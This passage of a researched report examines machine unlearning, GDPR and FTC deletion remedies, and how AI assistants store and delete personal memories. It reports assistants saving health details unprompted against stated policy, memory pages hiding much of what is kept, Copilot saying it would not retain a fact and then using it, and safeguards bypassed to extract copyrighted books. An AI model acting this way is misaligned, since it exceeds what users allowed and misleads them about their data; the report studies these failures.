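Using more shards preserves the saving for longer, but each model learns from less data. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over five percentage points even on simple tasks. At 20 shards, the results depended heavily on the task. The researchers also saved each model at intervals during training so they could restart from the last version that had not seen the deleted item. On a dataset of shopping records, they handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet,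 a much harder image-recognition task, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

These systems were small classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. An assistant built this way would need several language models, each trained on a fraction of the text, and some way to merge their sentences. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss by starting with a model already trained on public data and sharding only the later training. For an assistant, this could make it easier to delete a user's chat from a fine-tuning set. It would not help the doctor, because the guide would have entered the model during the earlier, unsharded training.

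### Adjusting a finished model

Approximate methods start with the finished model and change its weights. In ordinary training, software adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses this for the forget set, as *QUAIL* (2026) explains. Other methods add a second term to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They look for weights θ that minimise

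−L_F(θ) + λL_R(θ)

where L_F is the average loss on the forget set, L_R is the average loss on data the model should retain, and λ sets the importance of retaining it.

The first term has no natural stopping point, because the loss on the guide can keep rising. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that gradient ascent risks damaging knowledge the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation, a more stable variant, makes the forget set less likely relative to the original model's predictions. Some developers instead train the model to answer that it doesn't know.

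Removal can also raise a model's loss on a text above what it would be if the model had never been trained on it. The doctor's guide is ordinary medical prose, so a model trained without it would still predict much of its wording fairly well. If a model assigns very low probability to every sentence, the removal has gone too far, and the unusually high loss could reveal which text the provider tried to remove.

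### Whether the data comes back

Researchers usually test unlearning on a few shared datasets. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines three of them, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, in one toolkit. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. Because these authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere. MUSE covers the removal of books and news articles, and WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. TOFU's original score also compares the altered model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers omitted this comparison and counted a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

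A model can pass an unlearning test and then regain the information when compressed. Developers often store weights with fewer bits, a process called quantisation, so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Models that had passed at 16-bit precision recovered forgotten content at 4 bits, though not at 8. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit compression.

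Compressing a model can undo unlearning, probably because of rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a large unlearning update to Llama 3.1 8B changes each weight by about 0.000001, while the steps in a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. Rounding removes most of the changes, so the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original. The paper also cites earlier research that reported recovery of up to 83%.

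This weakness may be fixable. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method that changes the model's internal representations. It reports no consistent recovery of the removed information after the altered models were compressed to 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit compression somewhat reduced general performance. The paper tests its own method, so an independent replication would be more persuasive.

Further training can also restore what a model seemed to have lost. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by removing some of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 2 and then training it on the same material again. The model quickly recovered the answers when the removal had used gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or training to say "I don't know". Recovery alone proves little, because any model can learn from material it is given, but a model that relearns much faster than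 one that never saw the data has probably kept some of it. The paper's own method slowed relearning but still fell short of retraining without the data.

A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact from others it has kept. For example, unlearning might remove a doctor's workplace but leave the fact that she wrote the patient guide for a particular clinic. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* argues that unlearning should prevent such inferences, and that TOFU and MUSE overlook them. This standard is stricter than matching a model retrained without the deleted data, which could still make the same inference from the data that remained. A person who wants a fact kept private may reasonably want the stricter standard, but to meet it the provider would have to remove or alter true information that nobody asked it to delete.

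*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test and covers agents, which call tools and search stored documents as well as answering questions. It checked for leaks in six places: the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved text, final answer and a summary it gave on request. None of the twenty published weight-editing methods tested demonstrably removed personal details that the researchers had trained into the model. The only approach that achieved selective forgetting in these tests corrupted the model's input without changing its weights. The best-performing method also varied between base models, so a provider cannot assume that the best method in someone else's test will be the best for its own model.

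Yu and colleagues also placed details in the agent's prompt or in a document store, where editing the weights cannot remove them. The agent leaked them on 22% to 86% of queries, while TOFU and MUSE, which test only what the weights contain, detected no leak. These figures apply to an observer who can read the agent's whole record of work. A user who sees only the final answer might learn less, but the information would still be in the provider's logs.

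The tests above used fairly small open models, so they are indirect evidence about commercial assistants. But their results are consistent with the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), which concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the data and that most methods only suppress behaviour.

### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks certain content. If the model had learned the employee's test result, a filter could remove any sentence that contained both her name and the result. The provider can add a filter quickly and withdraw it if it blocks too much, and the model keeps its other abilities. However, the information stays in the weights, and anyone who obtained a copy of the model could run it without the filter. The provider would also have to keep some record of what to block.

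Filters and refusal training can also fail in deployed models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025 despite their safeguards, although most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. Ma and colleagues found that further training could undo Llama 3.1's protections against reciting text by changing only a tiny fraction of its weights.

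Developers favour filters as a response to deletion requests. In a consultation by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, they argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or technically infeasible. Cost is a serious objection to retraining for each request, but a filter does not erase the data from the model. A fairer compromise might be to filter at once and leave the data out of the next model.

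### Erasure rights in Europe

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions. The employee could invoke this right for her medical letter. Her request might extend beyond the stored conversation to the model itself if the provider trained on the chat and the weights still contain her data.

Whether weights contain personal data depends on the model. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to treat every trained model as anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must leave only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that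 the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Since people routinely compress and retrain open models, a provider that releases one should probably test compressed and retrained versions.

If a company trained a model unlawfully but can demonstrate that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that later use. The EDPB adds that merely asserting anonymity is not enough.

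If a regulator finds a violation, it can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider the risk to the people concerned, the cost, and whether the company could solve the problem by retraining. The employee therefore has no automatic right to a new model. The EDPB also suggests that companies could voluntarily let people like her report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the result. The company would then assess which unlearning techniques might address it.

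According to guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), people's data rights, including erasure, cover personal data in a training set and in the model itself. If a company has no other reliable way to erase data from the weights, it might have to retrain or withdraw the model to comply with a valid request.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete entire models. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel cite a 2019 order that required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from information collected without the necessary notice and consent. In a later case, Everalbum had used photos from its Ever app to develop facial recognition. According to the law firm Weil, the company had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole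 or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

The FTC has since used the remedy against several other companies. In 2022, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete children's data and any models developed with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that model deletion could become a standard penalty even when models are not the real issue. Settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed. The privacy group EPIC explains that a business should not keep profiting from models it built with improperly obtained data.

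Deleting a model certainly removes the data's influence, along with everything else the model learned. That loss may be acceptable for a facial recognition system built largely on the disputed photos. For a general-purpose model, "in part" could mean one source among millions, and an order in those terms would destroy a very expensive product. The *Bartz* settlement, by contrast, required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but let it keep its models.

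Everalbum had ninety days to comply. Mintz (2024), another law firm, reports that in January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in a compliance report to the FTC. Mintz takes this as proof that FTC orders have led companies to destroy algorithms, but the report was the company's own account. The order imposed reporting and compliance duties for twenty years, so the FTC has a basis for further questions.

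An inspector could check a deletion by searching the company's servers and backups for the files. Unlearning is harder to check because the model still exists, and the most convincing test is to compare it with one retrained without the data. A provider that had to train a full-size model for that comparison could deploy the retrained model instead of the unlearned one.

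## What assistants write to persistent memory

Persistent memory should be easier to control than training data, because the provider can correct or delete an entry without changing any weights. But users can only correct entries they know about. Assistants now save many details that nobody asked them to keep, and the memory page in a user's settings may show only some of them.

### From one conversation to another

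Suppose the hospital's letter, which the employee pasted into ChatGPT on her personal account, mentions that she has coeliac disease. Two months later she asks for a week of dinner ideas, and every recipe is gluten-free. Her diagnosis reached the second conversation in five steps:

1. A model reads the first conversation, either during the chat or afterwards.
2. The model selects details that could be useful again. It might pick the diagnosis and pass over the name of the ward.
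3. Software saves a record under her account, such as "User has coeliac disease".
4. When she asks about dinner, software looks for records that bear on the request.
5. It copies those records into the new context, where the model processes them along with her question.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the second and third steps in data that ChatGPT users had obtained from OpenAI. To save a memory, the model sent its text to an internal tool called *bio*, which returned "model set context updated". Saving a memory is therefore a tool call, like creating a calendar entry, but it doesn't need the user's approval because OpenAI's policy lets ChatGPT save useful details unprompted.

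Companies publish less about how assistants retrieve memories. Software can copy a short list of memories into every context, but it has to search a long one, often for records close in meaning to the request. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for personal context when that is likely to improve a response. It may also use remembered details to write web searches, so when the employee asks for a restaurant, ChatGPT could send a search engine a query for a gluten-free one.

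### Saved memories, old chats and summaries

Saved memories are short, separate entries that a user can read as a list. Chat history search looks up passages in old conversations, so it needs no such entries. It preserves what the user wrote, but anything in a stored chat can resurface. A synthesised summary is a profile that a background process writes from many conversations and keeps revising. This handles changing facts best, but one sentence in the profile may draw on several chats, which makes the source of a mistake harder to find.

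ChatGPT's memory started with saved memories in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares that system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The system wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries went out of date and could contradict one another. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one memory about marathon training and another about a sprained ankle.

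In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well, through a setting called "Reference chat history". OpenAI says the update introduced the first version of "dreaming", a background process that builds memories from many conversations. Dreaming supplemented the saved list until June 2026, when OpenAI launched a version that could work without it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT now writes a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The process also updates memories as time passes, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can return to the older list where OpenAI offers that option.

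OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. If the employee had linked her mailbox, ChatGPT might use her diagnosis in an answer even though she had never mentioned it in a chat.

OpenAI released the new system first to paying users in the US and planned to extend it to free users over the following weeks. The company said it had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth.

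### How well ChatGPT recalls facts

OpenAI tested the three generations of memory on requests that depend on something the user said earlier. In one example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT can give a specific answer only if it retrieves details of the user's camera and housing from past chats.

According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by The Decoder, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On requests whose correct answer changes over time, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

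The improvement is large, although the newest system still failed about one recall test in six. The tests measure whether a model correctly uses what it has stored, but not whether the user wanted ChatGPT to store it. A gluten-free dinner plan would count as a success even if the employee was alarmed that ChatGPT had kept her diagnosis.

### A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the US, through the research platform Prolific. The participants requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR's right of access, then donated them to the researchers. Sixty-five participants had saved memories, totaling 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations.

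The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to see whether the user had asked for it. They found an explicit request for only 84 entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT created the rest without one.

This search could have missed requests that used different wording or other languages, since the terms listed in the paper are English and most participants lived in Europe. But even if it had missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the entries on its own. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the system relied on strong cues, unless an ordinary remark about a job or a holiday often counted as one.

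The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and had it classify each entry. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, which Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The study's examples include names and details of someone's economic or social identity. GPT-4o labelled 7% of entries as containing data in the GDPR's more strictly protected "special categories", such as health and religion. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories.

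The 7% figure is closer than the 28% figure to the share of memories that are sensitive. The 28% figure may be too low as a legal estimate, because every entry belongs to a particular person's account and so, on a literal reading of Article 4(1), nearly all entries relate to someone identifiable. GPT-4o probably looked for identifying details in the wording of each entry. When two researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so the 28% and 7% figures are approximate.

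OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, including health details, unless the user asks. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 percent) contained sensitive information, but the researchers found only about 84 explicit requests to save anything. Even if all those requests had concerned sensitive information, which is unlikely, ChatGPT would still have saved about 60 sensitive entries without being asked.

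Some entries are intimate without falling into a special category. The researchers found a mental state, such as a wish, a belief or an emotion, in 52% of entries. Many of these are probably harmless, since wishes, goals and preferences were by far the most common type. But one entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions.

Most memories followed from what the user had written. GPT-4o checked entries against the user's wider history and classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user and another 14% as logical inferences. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9%, although uploaded files, which it could not see, may have supported some of them. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." A wrong guess about musical taste does little harm, but a similar guess about a medical letter could do more. If the employee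 had pasted in her mother's letter, ChatGPT might have saved the mother's diagnosis as the employee's.

All these entries came from the saved-memory tool. The study doesn't cover the profiles that ChatGPT now writes in the background by combining many conversations, which gives the model more room to guess.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

Exported memory entries cannot show whether an assistant also keeps details elsewhere. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) looked for such details by questioning five assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. They used free accounts and collected their data in June and July 2026.

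The researchers invented two people and gave each values for 83 attributes, from diet and job title to credit score, medical history and drug use. They chose unusual values so that the model would be unlikely to answer correctly by guessing or from general knowledge. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered ordinary tasks such as drafting emails and included some typing errors. The invented users revealed their details but never asked the assistant to remember anything. The full audit included about 3,800 sessions, some of which tested deletion, planted memory cues and leaks through email.

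To measure persistent memory separately, the researchers deleted the chat history and left the stored memories in place. They then checked for each attribute by reading the memory page where there was one, asking general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking targeted questions about single attributes, such as the user's blood type. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these methods revealed it.

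The table shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method revealed. The targeted-question figures are calculated from the gaps that Jarin and colleagues report, and Replika's total from the reported average.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Targeted questions | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
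| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

ChatGPT stored the most, including every financial attribute and every sensitive life event, such as divorce or bankruptcy. Claude stored the least and kept no identifiers, such as phone or passport numbers, but it also stored every financial attribute.

On average, targeted questions revealed 41.9% of the attributes, while the memory page showed 20.7%, about half as many. ChatGPT displayed a long list with much missing, while Copilot and Gemini displayed nothing. Claude had no such gap, though the two kinds of question together revealed five attributes that its memory page did not show.

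Asking an assistant a general question about what it remembers does not produce a complete list. On ChatGPT and Claude, the question revealed less than the memory page. On Gemini and Copilot, it revealed more than the page, which showed nothing, but still only about half of what the researchers eventually found.

Claude and Gemini stored similar amounts of information but differed in what they showed users. The researchers could manage Claude's memory entries in its settings. Google's documentation describes a similar option for Gemini, but the accounts used in the audit did not have it. Users with such accounts could reread their chats in their activity record but had no page showing what Gemini had saved from them.

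### How far to trust the audit

FORGETMENOT is a preprint, and its results come from two invented people. Each revealed dozens of private facts in about 13 conversations, probably far more than most users would in so short a time. ChatGPT kept 80.7% of this dense material, but a real user's memories could look quite different. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer revealed the right value. This seems a smaller concern, since its judgments matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 responses.

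Storage is harder to establish because the researchers had to infer it from the assistants' answers. An assistant might have answered from a hidden memory or from a deleted chat that the provider had not finished erasing. The second explanation is possible because all five assistants still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted both chats and memories. Assistants may also decline to reveal details they hold, so the audit could undercount what is stored.

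An attribute also seems to have counted as stored after a single correct answer. Targeted questions recovered 71.1% of the attributes from ChatGPT at least once, but only 35.0% of its individual answers contained the right value. A user who asked about a detail only once could easily get a false assurance that ChatGPT had not kept it.

The ChatGPT result is also hard to interpret because OpenAI was preparing to move free accounts to the new memory system in the same months, and the researchers cleared ChatGPT's memory through the older saved-memory controls. Their figures may therefore describe the old system or a mixture of the two.

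OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, come from sources it does not display individually, or are "unsuitable for the summary". The last category could cover almost anything. ChatGPT can also list sources below a response, such as a past chat or a connected email, which helps users see why an answer mentioned, for example, their diet. OpenAI says this list may also be incomplete.

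### Convenience and control

A memory that saved only what users explicitly asked for would be easy to control but not very useful. In the sample Dash and colleagues studied, it would have kept 84 of 2,050 entries. Amanda Caswell, in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, is keeping the new system on because she no longer has to repeat herself, and she thinks most people should do the same. She also points out that a false assumption ChatGPT makes about a user may affect every later answer, and is harder to notice than a false fact the user stated, which can be corrected quickly.

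The small number of requests, like a low opt-out rate for training, doesn't show that users approve. Users can't object to entries they have never seen, so the incomplete memory page weakens the argument that they accept the system because they could change it.

As a compromise, Jarin and colleagues propose that the assistant show a short notice when it saves something, giving the type of information, the purpose and how long the provider expects to keep it. The assistant would need the user's consent to save riskier categories of information. ChatGPT could then save the employee's preference for short recipes without interrupting her, but would have to ask before saving her diagnosis.

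This seems better than a single switch for all memory, but it depends on sorting details correctly. GPT-4o agreed with the human labellers 74% of the time, so an automated filter would probably make many mistakes. Some details also belong in two categories. For example, "eats gluten-free" is both a food preference and a strong hint about an illness. Asking too often would also bring back the problem of people clicking "allow" without reading.

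Users could also give the assistant less to save. Dash and colleagues trained models to spot personal details in a query and suggest a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of the reworded queries no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. They checked whether each query kept its meaning, but not whether the answer was as helpful. The employee could ask how to move a hospital appointment without mentioning her illness, but she could hardly get advice on her own test result without describing it. This method also makes users responsible for limiting what the provider collects.

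Providers can make the cautious setting the default, as OpenAI does for some customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in enterprise workspaces for regulated industries, the improved memory stays off until an administrator makes it available. OpenAI also tells these customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature, because it isn't covered by the agreement that US health privacy law requires for such data. On personal accounts, OpenAI advises users to review their memory settings and to use an unpersonalised temporary chat for anything they don't want remembered, but they would have to know this before entering the information.

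## Deleting persistent memory

Suppose the employee finds out why ChatGPT keeps suggesting gluten-free recipes and wants her coeliac diagnosis erased. She can delete the entry "User has coeliac disease" in her memory settings, but that removes only one record. The diagnosis may remain in old chats, in files, and in replies that imply it without naming it.

### Where one diagnosis can survive

The table follows OpenAI's page on memory, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

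| Place | What it might hold | What the user can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat | The hospital letter she pasted | Delete the chat | Saved memories and separately saved files |
| The model's replies | Gluten-free recipes in a later chat | Delete that chat too | Other chats that touch on her diet |
| Saved memory | "User has coeliac disease" | Delete the entry | Mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
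| Memory summary | A line about her diet | Correct or delete it | The chats and files behind it |
| Search index | Numerical codes that help software find her messages by meaning | Nothing directly | Depends on the provider |
| Uploaded file | A scan of the letter in her Library | Delete the file | Chats that discuss it |
| Connected account | The hospital's email in Gmail | Disconnect Gmail | The email itself, and chats that already used it |
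| Logs and backups | Copies kept for debugging or recovery | Nothing directly | Copies that have not yet expired |

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control is easy to misread. It reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the chat, file or email that contains it. That might suit someone who is tired of reminders about a former partner, but it wouldn't help the employee if she wants OpenAI to stop storing her diagnosis.

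"Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches Memory off, but it does not delete past chats. If she later turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats, and her diagnosis could return without her mentioning it again. Turning off "Reference chat history" removes what ChatGPT has derived from old chats, but leaves the chats and her saved memories.

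For a thorough deletion, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove it from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), Library files and connected apps. The employee would have to find all of these herself. Searching for "coeliac" should find the hospital letter, but it could miss a conversation about where to buy rice flour.

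### The 30-day periods

OpenAI uses a period of 30 days for several kinds of data:

- A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days.
- OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.
- After a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days.
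- The same limit applies to temporary chats.
- OpenAI's guidance for enterprise customers adds that backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days.

OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer if it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. It gives no maximum period for either exception. OpenAI keeps files uploaded to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured, until someone deletes that GPT.

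Providers can delete stored memory without waiting for users to notice a problem. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once a system no longer needs it. A provider could follow this recommendation by letting unused memories expire.

### Replies that still carry the fact

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) tested deletion on three assistants in August 2026. She told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget the fact, which reappeared in the next exchange. She also deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memories. Copilot responded that it would not retain the fact, but then referred to it anyway because it was still in the chat.

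The problem in her Gemini example is harder to fix. The user said they lived in Paris, asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and then deleted every message that mentioned Paris by name. Gemini's answers about the Seine and the Louvre remained. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the user's preferred city.

Ohrimenko proposes a definition of deletion that would cover these leftovers. Let context(m′) be the set of messages the model received when it wrote the reply m′. If that set included m, then m′ may carry information from m, and so may any later reply whose context included m′. The dependence set of m contains m itself and every reply reached by repeating this step:

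Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ with m ∈ context(m′)

To delete m, the system must remove everything in Dep(m) and keep the rest of the history.

In an example chat of eight messages (m1 to m8), the employee writes the odd-numbered messages and the assistant writes the even-numbered ones. She mentions her coeliac disease in m1, then asks for a dinner idea (m3), the number of grams in a pound (m5) and a restaurant near her office (m7).

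| Reply | Content | Context if it includes all earlier messages | Context if it includes only relevant messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| m2 | Acknowledges the diagnosis | m1 | m1 |
| m4 | Suggests a gluten-free dinner | m1 to m3 | m1, m3 |
| m6 | Converts pounds to grams | m1 to m5 | m5 |
| m8 | Suggests a restaurant | m1 to m7 | m1, m7 |

If the context includes all earlier messages, m1 is in the context of all four replies. Tracing what depends on those replies adds no other messages, so Dep(m1) = {m1, m2, m4, m6, m8}. One worked example in Ohrimenko's paper, on a similar chat, omits m6. That matches the last column of the table, but not a chat in which the context includes all earlier messages.

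Shortening the context does not solve the problem. If the assistant saw only the last five messages, it would not see m1 when writing m8. But it would see m4, which it wrote with m1 in its context, so the restaurant suggestion could still reflect her diagnosis.

### How DeLLM tracks and deletes messages

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that sits between the user and the model:

1. When the user sends a message, DeLLM searches its store for earlier messages with a similar meaning. In the tests, it selected at most five.
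2. It sends the new message and the selected ones to a model that has no memory of its own.
3. It stores the new message and the reply. In a provenance graph, it also records a link to the reply from each message in the reply's context.
4. When the user asks to delete something, it finds the matching messages, follows the links to every reply that depends on them, and removes them all.

The selection in the first step limits how much DeLLM has to delete later. In the employee's chat, the conversion to grams would depend only on her question about it, so it would remain after m1 is deleted. Many assistants always include the latest exchange in the context, which under Ohrimenko's definition makes each reply depend on the one before it. Deleting an early message would then remove every later reply.

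She tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models on short statements about 100 fictional people and on TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. The comparison system kept the whole conversation in its context and had instructions to remove information when asked. The table shows how often each system still answered correctly about a fact after the user asked it to delete that fact.

| System | Fictional people, gpt-4.1-nano | Fictional people, gpt-5-nano | TOFU, gpt-4.1-nano | TOFU, gpt-5-nano |
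|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Full conversation | 96% | 98.5% | 70% | 95% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |

Asking the comparison system to forget facts had almost no effect. On TOFU with gpt-5-nano, its accuracy on those facts rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because each request repeated the fact and put it closer to the question. DeLLM avoids this by not storing deletion requests.

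DeLLM's scores came close to those of a model with no memory. Ohrimenko puts the gap at no more than 1.5 percentage points, but her TOFU results for gpt-5-nano show a gap of 2.5. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. She also inspected the store by hand and found nothing left that contained the answers, so the remaining correct answers were probably guesses.

Selective context had mixed effects on ordinary recall. On questions about long conversations between people, DeLLM scored 79% and 69% with the two models, compared with 84% and 76% for the system that received everything. On TOFU, DeLLM scored higher than that system, with 89% and 84% against 68% and 82%, perhaps because irrelevant text no longer interfered with the model's answers.

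A simpler method is to delete every message close enough in meaning to the deletion request. In a smaller test, this method had to delete so many messages to match DeLLM's deletion rate that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

### The cost of strict deletion

Strict deletion can remove harmless replies. If the assistant had consulted the employee's diagnosis while helping her plan a holiday, deleting the diagnosis would also delete the itinerary, even if the itinerary had nothing to do with food.

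DeLLM's results provide little evidence about this drawback. Ohrimenko measured whether the system could still answer questions about other facts the user had stated. But DeLLM's links lead only to the model's replies, so a deletion removes the user's own messages only if they match the request. DeLLM would therefore still score well on this test even if a user lost months of useful advice.

For the same reason, strict deletion can remove too little. If the user writes "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to the Seine", the second message also reveals the location, but it isn't linked to the first, so deleting the first leaves the second in memory.

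Memory summaries are another difficulty, since a profile written from a hundred chats depends on all of them, and so does every reply that uses the profile. Ohrimenko suggests rebuilding the summary from the remaining chats whenever the user deletes one. She also suggests looser rules, such as deleting only the replies that had the message directly in their context, or estimating how much each message influenced a reply. Her most practical suggestion may be to show the user everything the system is about to delete, with the reasons, and ask for confirmation, which would let the employee keep her itinerary.

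Ohrimenko reported her findings on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to the companies. They acknowledged her reports, but her paper mentions no explanation or planned fix from any of them.

### What five assistants revealed after deletion

The FORGETMENOT audit, which gave assistants the details of two invented people, also tested deletion. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. They tested both ordinary chats and chats with pasted text containing cues such as "remember".

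The middle columns of the table show how often the assistants gave the right value when asked directly. In each pair, the first figure was measured after the researchers deleted only the chats, and the second after they also deleted the memories. The last column averages both kinds of chat and also includes prompts meant to coax out a value, such as an urgent request to complete a sentence. Replika's first figures are calculated from the reported averages.

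| Assistant | Ordinary chats | Chats with memory cues | Average after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 21% → 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% | 2.1% |

Deletion worked much better on Claude and Gemini than on ChatGPT and Replika. The details that remained after deletion were often sensitive. ChatGPT still revealed one invented person's ulcerative colitis and estrangement from their parents, and Replika still revealed self-harm.

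Copilot stored more details from the chats with memory cues than from ordinary chats, yet it revealed far fewer of them after deletion (1.9%, compared with 23.8% for ordinary chats). Its average of 10.4% doesn't describe either result well. The researchers do not explain the difference. In the ordinary chats, Copilot's rate barely changed when they deleted the memories, which suggests that the deletion had failed or had not yet taken effect. Microsoft might also have changed something between the two tests. Repeating the ordinary-chat test would help show which explanation is right.

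The option to delete all memories was missing from the Gemini test accounts, so the researchers repeated the procedure they had used to delete the chats. Gemini's drop to zero may therefore be partly due to the passage of time.

The study does not fully rule out lucky guesses. A correct guess at a rare illness is unlikely, but a household's size or a person's drinking habits would be easier to guess. Putting the same questions to a new account that had never received the details would measure the guessing rate, but the paper reports no such control. Ohrimenko's models with no memory correctly answered no more than 2% of the questions about fictional people but about a third of those on TOFU, so the guessing rate depends heavily on the questions. Guessing probably can't explain all of ChatGPT's 26.7%, given how specific some of its answers were, but it could explain much of Claude's 2.1%.

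A 48-hour wait also cannot rule out delayed deletion, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days. A second test after a month would have distinguished slow deletion from failed deletion. Slow deletion is still a problem, because users who delete a memory would reasonably expect the assistant to stop using it at once, even if backups take longer to clear. The paper includes no response from any of the five companies.

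### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

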